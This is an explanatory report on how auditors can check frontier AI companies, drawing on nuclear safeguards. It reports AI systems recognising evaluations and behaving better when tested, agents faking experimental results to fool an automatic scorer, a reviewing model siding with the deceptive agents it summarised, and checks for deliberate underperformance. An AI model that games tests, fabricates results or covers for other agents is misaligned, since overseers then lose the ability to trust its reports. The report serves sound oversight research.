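A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given a random test item and a random real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test item as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

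An evaluation can miss problems if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and that a lack of awareness made them more common.

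The training may still have worked, since test awareness might explain only part of the drop. But the training's effect is hard to determine because the researchers could not observe the same model in situations it never identified as tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, but in only 1% of the tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers would see misbehaviour in 2.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate of 10%. Testers would learn more from tests that look like ordinary work, or from records of actual use.

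### Whether the company or the model misled the auditor

An AI auditor has to consider whether the company is lying, as a nuclear inspector does with a government, but also whether the model is misleading people. A model can mislead everyone, including the company's own staff, even when the company is entirely honest.

In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI assured the investigators that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign of removals. Yet at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that the agents had faked. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling an automatic scorer, not people. Even so, a company that handed over its complete records would have handed over some false ones. Auditors cannot trust such a log the way inspectors trusted South Africa's old logbooks,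 because the agent it describes was able to alter it.

An early search for deception missed the faked results, possibly in part because it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain a problem, a random sample of 10 has a 48% chance of including none of them.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all in six days. They had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol often sided with the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no specific instance of Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one. They also could not question the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers.

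If a company may be misleading the auditor, it helps to get original records, talk to staff in private, compare the company's account with outside evidence, and punish false statements. If the problem is the model, the auditor needs records that the model cannot change, tests that resemble ordinary use, access to its written reasoning, and a different model to help with the analysis. Honest staff cannot tell an auditor what a model has hidden from them, and a test result that managers left out of a report will not show up in the model's reasoning.

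METR used both kinds of remedy when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. To check the company, METR had OpenAI answer questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence, but they would have been little use if OpenAI had wanted to deceive it. Only the highest of the four grades proposed by Brundage and colleagues would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that grade.

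Investigators should also distinguish poor measurement from concealment by finding out whether anyone at the company knew the truth when the check took place. More access would have helped if someone knew and withheld it, but if nobody knew, it would only have given the auditor the same bad number sooner, and the remedy is a better test. Leaked questions and short time limits are usually cases of poor measurement, unless the developer deliberately trained on the questions or chose weak tests to get a low score.

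The reason an audit or evaluation missed a problem is not always clear. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside test of the customer product could not have revealed this. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August report, which suggests a mistake more than a cover-up, but an auditor would still want to know when Anthropic's staff first noticed.

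### Classifying a new miss

After a miss, an auditor can work through these steps and record every cause that applies, since there is often more than one.

1. Write down what the check reported, what turned out to be true, and the date to which each statement applies.
2. Find where the evidence of the truth was at the time. If the agreed questions, dates or systems excluded it, the scope was a cause.
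3. If the evidence was within the scope, find out whether the auditor saw it or only the developer's description of it.
4. Compare the tested model with the one in use, including its instructions and filters.
5. Repeat the test in three ways. If the score falls with new questions of equal difficulty, the old ones may have leaked. If it rises with better tools or more time, the first test drew out too little. If behaviour changes when the test looks more like ordinary work, the model may have recognised the original.
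6. Establish who knew the truth: the company, the model's own reasoning, or nobody.

These steps explain why the check failed but not why a model misbehaved. To learn why models misbehave, METR wants independent researchers to study the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

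Anthropic's statement of August 2026 is a useful test case because it looks at first like concealment. The company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The fair comparison is with what Anthropic had reason to believe in mid-July, not with METR's estimate for October, by which time the models had improved. The statement was too confident by that standard, because Anthropic itself thought a factor above two was plausible and one of its indicators was 1.97.

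The relevant evidence concerned Anthropic's own research, so it fell within the report's scope. But outsiders saw only a short description of it, which left out the doubts in the private version and the scores of the unreleased models. Accepting the developer's account was therefore one cause of the miss. Nobody had tested the wrong version, and there is no sign that leaked questions or a model recognizing tests played a part.

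Repeating the measurement shows that audits can also miss problems because the measurement is uncertain. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. It is also not obvious what to measure. Anthropic's statement was about the speed of research, METR mainly estimated how fast the models were improving, and employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

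At the last step, Anthropic mildly concealed its uncertainty by leaving it out of the public text, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else knew the true factor. Publishing the private estimate with its full range would have corrected the public statement in August. It would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which METR still could not measure precisely after eleven weeks with the company's data.

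## Designing access and completeness checks for AI audits

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to list its nuclear material in a standard form before inspectors begin work. An AI auditor usually finds only system cards and internal documents that the developer wrote for other purposes. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her main concern is the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody yet knows how to measure. But a company can already say which models it has, where its chips are and which tests it ran, and an auditor needs those facts to check completeness.

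### What the developer should list

A useful declaration would have four parts.

| List | What belongs on it | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Public products, internal models, intermediate versions, versions for particular customers, and copies at customers' sites | A model more dangerous than the one the auditor tests |
| Training runs | Every run above a set size, including abandoned runs and further training of old models, plus a total for smaller runs | A large run split into small ones |
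| Computing sites | Owned and rented data centres, with the number of chips and dates of use | A place to train without records |
| Evaluations | Every test that staff started, with the model version, the result and the reason if they dropped it | Bad results, or many failed attempts behind one good score |

Brundage and colleagues use the term *portfolio blindness* for an audit that examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. The finding may be right for that system but not for others, such as any internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

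The timing of the list also matters, as it did for Iraq's half-built plants. A developer that lists a model only at release may already have used it internally for months, so developers should list each training run when they decide to start it. Listing only runs above a minimum size would leave a gap, much as excluding impure uranium did in Iraq. Reporting the total computing used in smaller runs would at least show how much falls below the threshold.

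Auditors can check the four lists against one another, because every model came from a training run, every run used chips at some site, and every evaluation tested some model. If an evaluation tested a model that isn't on the list of models, that list is incomplete. The IAEA can compare one government's reported exports with another's reported imports, but a developer writes all four lists itself and can make them agree. This check will therefore mostly catch carelessness.

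Krawec mapped 24 IAEA tools to possible AI equivalents, including two that resemble these lists. The first is a hardware inventory, in which a company or data centre operator would confidentially report its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to compel companies to report. The second is voluntary public reporting on matters such as computing use, incidents and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards, which Krawec rates as medium. Developers already publish system cards, and they might report more in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

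These ratings are for an international scheme. A single auditor could require a hardware inventory by contract without waiting for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, so the inventory's rating may be too low for a private audit. Voluntary reporting is easier to start but is a weaker check on completeness, because the developer chooses what to add.

### Four levels of access

How well auditors can test the lists depends on what they are allowed to inspect. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels and give very rough cost estimates for them.

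| Level | What auditors get | What they take on trust | Ready? (view in January 2026) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of remote access to several versions of a system, the option to switch off its filters, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Yes | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of chip use, and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
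| 3, high | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering, tests of the chips themselves, several separate audit teams, and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

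Moving from level 2 to level 3 improves completeness checks the most. Auditors at level 2 can repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and catch cherry-picked results in the areas they sample. They cannot detect an undisclosed training run or a hidden system. Levels 1 and 2 therefore mainly test what nuclear safeguards call correctness.

Level 1 was the best existing practice in January 2026 because developers that offered more than public access usually did so for one model at a time. To reach level 2, companies and auditors still had to agree on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

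Level 3 also required better technology. Auditors would need logs that the company could not secretly rewrite and a reliable account of all its computing, which Brundage and colleagues call technically challenging. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors. At level 4, auditors would also have to show that nobody had tampered with the chips, partly by destroying some of them for examination, and governments would probably have to take part. The target dates for both levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

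### Pilots since January 2026

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this improves on testing a finished product because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. A test of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face.

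Some later assessments went less deep. METR's (2026) evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release fits level 1. METR had ten business days of remote access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models came closer to level 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it, with internal data on training compute and staff numbers. But level 2 includes direct access to key systems, and METR did not examine the unreleased models.

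OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

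METR's part covers a single training run, which OpenAI describes as its largest yet to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let METR set its own priorities within that run. This improves on the seven fixed questions of the Hugging Face investigation, but METR would need a complete list of runs to confirm that this one is the largest. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

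The pilot also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether the evidence most likely to embarrass it is published.

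Interviews with staff are too useful to give up. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also fear that auditors who share an office with staff will come to think like them. Companies could reduce that risk by regularly replacing some auditors, though new auditors would need time to learn the company's systems.

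Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

### Protecting secrets without hiding the answer

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run it. Published details of dangerous abilities could help criminals, and details of training methods could help competitors.

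Managed access, which would let a textile firm cover a new loom during a visit, can also work at an AI company. The company can have auditors work in its offices on monitored computers, or show the most sensitive files to only a few of them. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions can train its model on them. Researchers have tried to solve both problems with *secure enclaves*, sealed-off parts of a chip in which a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested this approach, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

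Managed access works best when the secret is unrelated to what inspectors are checking. A firm's secret loom is irrelevant to whether the firm is enriching uranium, but in an AI audit the secret is often the evidence auditors need. If, during the audit, Anthropic had withheld the data it later redacted from METR's report, METR would have had little to analyse.

An audit contract needs separate rules for what auditors may see and what they may publish. Under its agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

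Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because the IAEA also keeps most of its evidence about each state confidential, and its public conclusions are much shorter than METR's report. But the IAEA answers to a board of governments, and a state with a comprehensive agreement cannot choose another inspectorate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Someone other than Anthropic should be able to check that it keeps to this. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and at level 3 an oversight body would also receive it.

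A developer may also refuse to show auditors something. An audit contract could borrow the Additional Protocol's rule and require the company to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the auditors in another way. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do, and they want an independent body to settle disputes. If refusals didn't count, a company could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence, as North Korea might have done if the IAEA's Board had needed proof of hidden plutonium.

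### An account of computing power

A developer could leave a large training run off its list, but the run would still have used many chips for weeks or months. Auditors can estimate how much computing the company's chips did and subtract the uses it declared. This method, called *compute accounting*, resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simple formula for auditing the customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing:

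operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the developer declares training runs that add up to 2.0 × 10^26, auditors need an explanation for the other 1.1 × 10^26, which is about what 35,000 of the chips would perform over the same period.

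The gap depends heavily on the utilisation figure. If 40% is wrong by a fifth in either direction, the true figure is between 32% and 48%, the total is between 2.5 and 3.7 × 10^26, and the gap is between 0.5 and 1.7 × 10^26. The largest gap in that range is more than three times the smallest.

The company may also have innocent explanations. The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how auditors might work through the gap.

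| Possible use | Operations (× 10^26) | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations during declared training | 0.4 | The training code, and a rerun of part of the job |
| Answering customers' requests | 0.3 | Traffic and billing records |
| Training that crashed and started again | 0.2 | Error logs and saved versions |
| Small experiments and evaluations | 0.1 | Job records and the list of evaluations |
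| Still unexplained | 0.1 | |

Chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the training strictly requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could use this difference to hide forbidden work. Auditors and developers have to agree on whether to count only the necessary operations or everything the chips do. If the declaration uses one measure and the estimate of total computing uses the other, the two will differ even when nobody has hidden anything.

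Only 0.1 × 10^26 operations remain unexplained in the example, but the uncertainty in utilisation amounts to about 0.6 × 10^26 operations. Even if every other figure is exact, the chips could have performed up to 0.7 × 10^26 undeclared operations, enough for a hidden run about a third the size of all the declared training. To detect a hidden run of 0.1 × 10^26 operations, auditors would need to know the utilisation to within about 3% of its value. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large reprocessing plants.

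Better records would reduce the error. Auditors could use the log of each job instead of an average for the whole data centre, and rerun a random part of some jobs to check the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors outside the chips that would help auditors estimate chip use independently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would issue a receipt for each job. A developer would then show that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. These methods would be most useful at levels 3 and 4, where auditors do not simply accept the company's logs.

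The developer can leave some operations unexplained if it shows that they are too few for the kind of run that worries the auditors. Nuclear inspectors similarly plan around a significant quantity. Someone must set the threshold before the audit, or the developer and the auditors will argue over whether the unexplained operations matter.

Auditors also need to start recording early. If inspectors doubt the records at a plutonium store, they can weigh the plutonium, but a finished calculation leaves no material to measure. Once a company has deleted its logs, auditors may be no better off than the inspectors who reached North Korea's reactor after its operators had mixed up the fuel rods.

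The account covers only chips that the auditors know about. Even if it balanced perfectly at every listed data centre, it would not reveal a rented one that the company left out. Similarly, inspectors who checked 25 of 100 buildings perfectly would learn nothing about the other 75.

### How far chips resemble nuclear material

To find large training runs, auditors could reasonably track chips the way nuclear inspectors track plutonium. Chips can be counted, they need buildings and electricity, and large training runs require a great many of them. Baker estimates that inspecting the data centres used for the largest runs would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so there is precedent for disclosing data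 centre locations, though companies may object. Baker's favourable comparison with nuclear safeguards depends on further work on inspection methods that keep data private, and on developers being unable to use consumer chips to evade the rules.

Unlike plutonium, chips are used mostly for lawful work. Training and other uses consist of the same basic arithmetic, so a quick look at a busy chip will not show what it is being used for. With compute accounting, auditors confirm enough lawful uses to show that the remaining computation is too small for a forbidden run, so they don't need to recognise the run itself. This works less well as a company's lawful use grows. If a company performs 100 × 10^26 operations a year for its customers, a 1% error in that figure could hide a run of 10^26 operations.

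Copying is a bigger problem. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves less in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so no balance will show a loss. Running many copies still takes many chips, so auditors could look for those instead, and Baker's approach suits this because it concentrates on large data centres. But a criminal may need only a few copies, which could run on hardware that no auditor would count. For stolen models, logs of who opened or moved the weights are likely to be more useful than tracking computing use, although a skilled thief might alter the logs.

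A model can also become more capable without a large new training run. Developers can give it further training, better tools or more time to work on a problem. Raising the token limit alone improved models' results in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. Researchers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a threshold that covers every dangerous run today will miss some later. Baker suggests updating the threshold as methods improve. Auditors could also repeat their tests whenever a developer changes a model substantially, whatever the size of the training run. Both measures are sensible, but they face the same difficulties as other uses of model evaluations.

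### Planning an audit around routes to harm

An account of computing can miss these dangers, so an audit plan should cover other routes too. An auditor can adapt the IAEA's acquisition path analysis by listing the ways a company could end up with a dangerous model in use without outsiders knowing about it.

| Route | Traces it may leave | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains a large model in secret | Extra chips, electricity use and long jobs | Account of computing, visits to data centres |
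| Staff make a listed model more capable | Short training jobs, new tools | Job logs, repeat tests |
| Staff use a listed model without its safeguards | Changed filters and permissions | Settings, usage logs, interviews |
| Someone copies the weights | Unusual access or large transfers | Security logs, attempted break-ins by the auditors |
| AI agents act without permission | Messages between agents, misuse of shared systems | Monitoring records, random transcripts |

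The last row has no nuclear equivalent, because uranium does not leave a store by itself. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, nobody at OpenAI had decided to break in. The audit plan must therefore cover what the company does not know about as well as what it might conceal.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI already follows one route in this way. Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to work against their developers' controls, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A problem missed at one stage may still be found at another. But the stages are not independent, since a model that hides its reasoning well may escape detection at all of them.

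As in nuclear safeguards planning, auditors should start with evidence that can help detect several routes to a violation. A complete log of computing jobs would help them detect secret training, improvements to listed models and unauthorised agents. They should spend more of the budget on this log than on another round of tests on the public product, which would help detect almost none of these.

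Auditors need to check faster routes more often. The IAEA's shortest category for how long a state would need to obtain weapon material is up to two years, whereas further training an existing model might take three weeks. If auditors visit once every 26 weeks and can see only what is happening that day, they have about a 12% chance of arriving during those three weeks. More visits would help a little, but it would be cheaper to have the company keep tamper-proof records for at least 26 weeks, so that one visit covers the whole period.

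Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, carry out a special review after a major release or serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

### What the conclusion may claim

AI auditors could adopt the IAEA's distinction between a conclusion about declared material and one about all material. At levels 1 and 2, they should limit their conclusions to the models and practices they examined. They would need level 3 or above to have the evidence to say that a company had disclosed every large training run.

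In Brundage and colleagues' examples of suitable wording, a level 1 auditor might write that a three-week test through remote access found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 3 auditor could write that the account of computing rules out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. The level 1 statement includes the time and access the auditors had, so a reader can see how hard they looked. But a company may quote only its favourable half in an advertisement, so the contract should forbid that.

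The conclusion also needs an expiry date or a list of changes that would cancel it, such as new tools, weaker filters or further training. For the imaginary developer with 100,000 chips, a fair conclusion might read as follows:

- From 1 July to 28 September, the declared training runs at the listed sites matched the job logs that the auditors sampled.
- The auditors could not rule out undeclared computing of up to 0.7 × 10^26 operations at those sites, and they did not search for other sites.
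- The company withheld the records of one internal model, and the auditors draw no conclusion about it.
- These findings lapse if the company retrains a listed model or changes its safeguards.

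## Using information from outside the audited AI company

Auditors can account for computing only on the chips they know about, and they start from lists the developer writes. To find a model or data centre missing from those lists, they need evidence from someone else. Outsiders can also find things the developer doesn't know, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July attack.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it cannot settle | How it can mislead |
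|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal models, dropped tests, ignored warnings | What other teams did | Grudges, hearsay, a partial view |
| Incident reports | Harm or loss of control that has already happened | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Developers that report honestly look worse |
| Chip sales | How many chips a buyer received | What the buyer did with them | Resale and middlemen |
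| Power use and satellite images | The size and progress of large data centres | What the chips were computing, and for whom | Half-empty halls, equipment that belongs to a neighbour |
| Cloud records | Rented computing that the developer did not list | The purpose of each job | Accounts in a subsidiary's name |
| Users | Weak filters or changed behaviour in a released product | Models used only inside the company | One-off answers, edited screenshots |
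| Other developers | Attacks on their systems, flaws that similar models share | A rival's internal decisions | Commercial rivalry |

Records of chip sales and cloud use are useful because companies other than the audited one keep them. For example, according to Cleanview, an energy data company, SpaceX disclosed in an investor filing that its AI business xAI had agreed in May 2026 to rent computing to Anthropic. Anthropic's auditor could check that the data centres involved are on Anthropic's list. But most such contracts stay private, and cloud companies have little reason to volunteer facts about a good customer, just as governments had little reason to share what they knew about Iraq's purchases.

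### What satellite images have found

*Data Centers*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) for computing equipment. Epoch's staff identify cooling equipment in satellite images, estimate how much power it could support, and compare the result with permits and company statements.

These comparisons sometimes contradict what companies announce. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the Memphis site had only about 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the computing equipment there at 239 MW that month and 946 MW by mid-June, so the company's claim of 1 GW was more premature than invented. If an auditor had used 1 GW to estimate how much computing the site did in January, the estimate would have been about four times too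 high, and the company would have appeared to be hiding a huge training run.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the construction company Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The evidence was clearer at xAI's first Colossus site, also in Memphis, where a photograph taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

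Outsiders miscount too. Campaign groups that sued xAI in April 2026 over another set of turbines, in Mississippi, believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May.

Satellite images are much worse at showing what happens indoors. Analysts cannot see the chips, and their estimate of the first Colossus site's power ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. They also struggle to find unknown data centres, because many look like warehouses and smaller ones occupy existing buildings. An auditor would usually need a tip about where to look, as inspectors did with Natanz.

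A developer could hide a lot of computing even at a well-known site. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. In June, Colossus 2 had as much computing power as about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the difference between 60% and 80% is roughly 220,000 chips, more than twice the imaginary developer's entire stock of 100,000. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's AI business also share the site, and an image cannot show who is using which part.

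Public trackers of AI incidents cover only incidents that someone has made public. The AI Incident Database, for instance, gathers reports of harm mainly from the press and public submissions. It can still help an auditor notice that several customers have had the same problem.

### A public database and a monitoring network

Krawec proposes a public AI counterpart to the IAEA's database of open-source information. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, leaks, social media posts and shipping records for computing hardware, labelled by company, country, model and hardware. An auditor could search it for a model that appears in a research paper but not in the developer's declaration.

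Krawec rates the proposal as highly feasible because a funded research group could build the database from public information without the consent of any government or developer. That rating reflects how easy the database would be to set up, and is little indication of how much hidden work it would expose. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. It would be most useful when compared with what developers disclose voluntarily and what outsiders measure or inspect for themselves. A developer trying to mislead an auditor would then have to keep all three sources consistent while controlling only its own disclosures.

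In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed a more ambitious system for a future AI treaty in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University. Their Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use patterns, and any technical data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd or a government requested a visit, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

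The proposal draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties. Under those treaties, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by governments to check each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Under past treaties, governments rarely demanded an inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful protector.

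Such a network is a sensible response to a real problem, but it could produce many false alarms. If it checks 100 data centres once a month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 12 false alarms a year. If one company a year starts a hidden run, and the network has an 80% chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 16 will be real.

Now suppose inspectors act only when a second, equally accurate source agrees. False alarms drop to about one every eight years, and roughly five alarms in six are real. But the chance of catching the hidden run falls from 80% to 64%. These figures assume the two sources are independent.

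### Reporting channels in California and the European Union

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, *SB 53*, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

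As enacted, the law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had also deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Auditors cannot get the incident reports through a public-records request, because SB 53 exempts them, along with the summaries that large developers submit about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but it will be anonymised. An audit contract should therefore require the developer to give the auditor copies of everything it sends to the state.

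SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage AI risks. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that they need only "reasonable cause" to believe their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake. They may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or authorised investigators, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. If the company retaliates, they can sue. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

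Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every quarter, they must summarise the reports and their responses for officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Auditors could ask for those summaries. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state agencies will need specialist expertise to evaluate what they receive.

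The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. These range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

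Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the AI Office has had a confidential online channel since November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

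### The dismissals at OpenAI

Neither set of rules is designed mainly for employees who talk to outside evaluators as part of their job. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were all safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

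Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

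In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI ever put that allegation to them.

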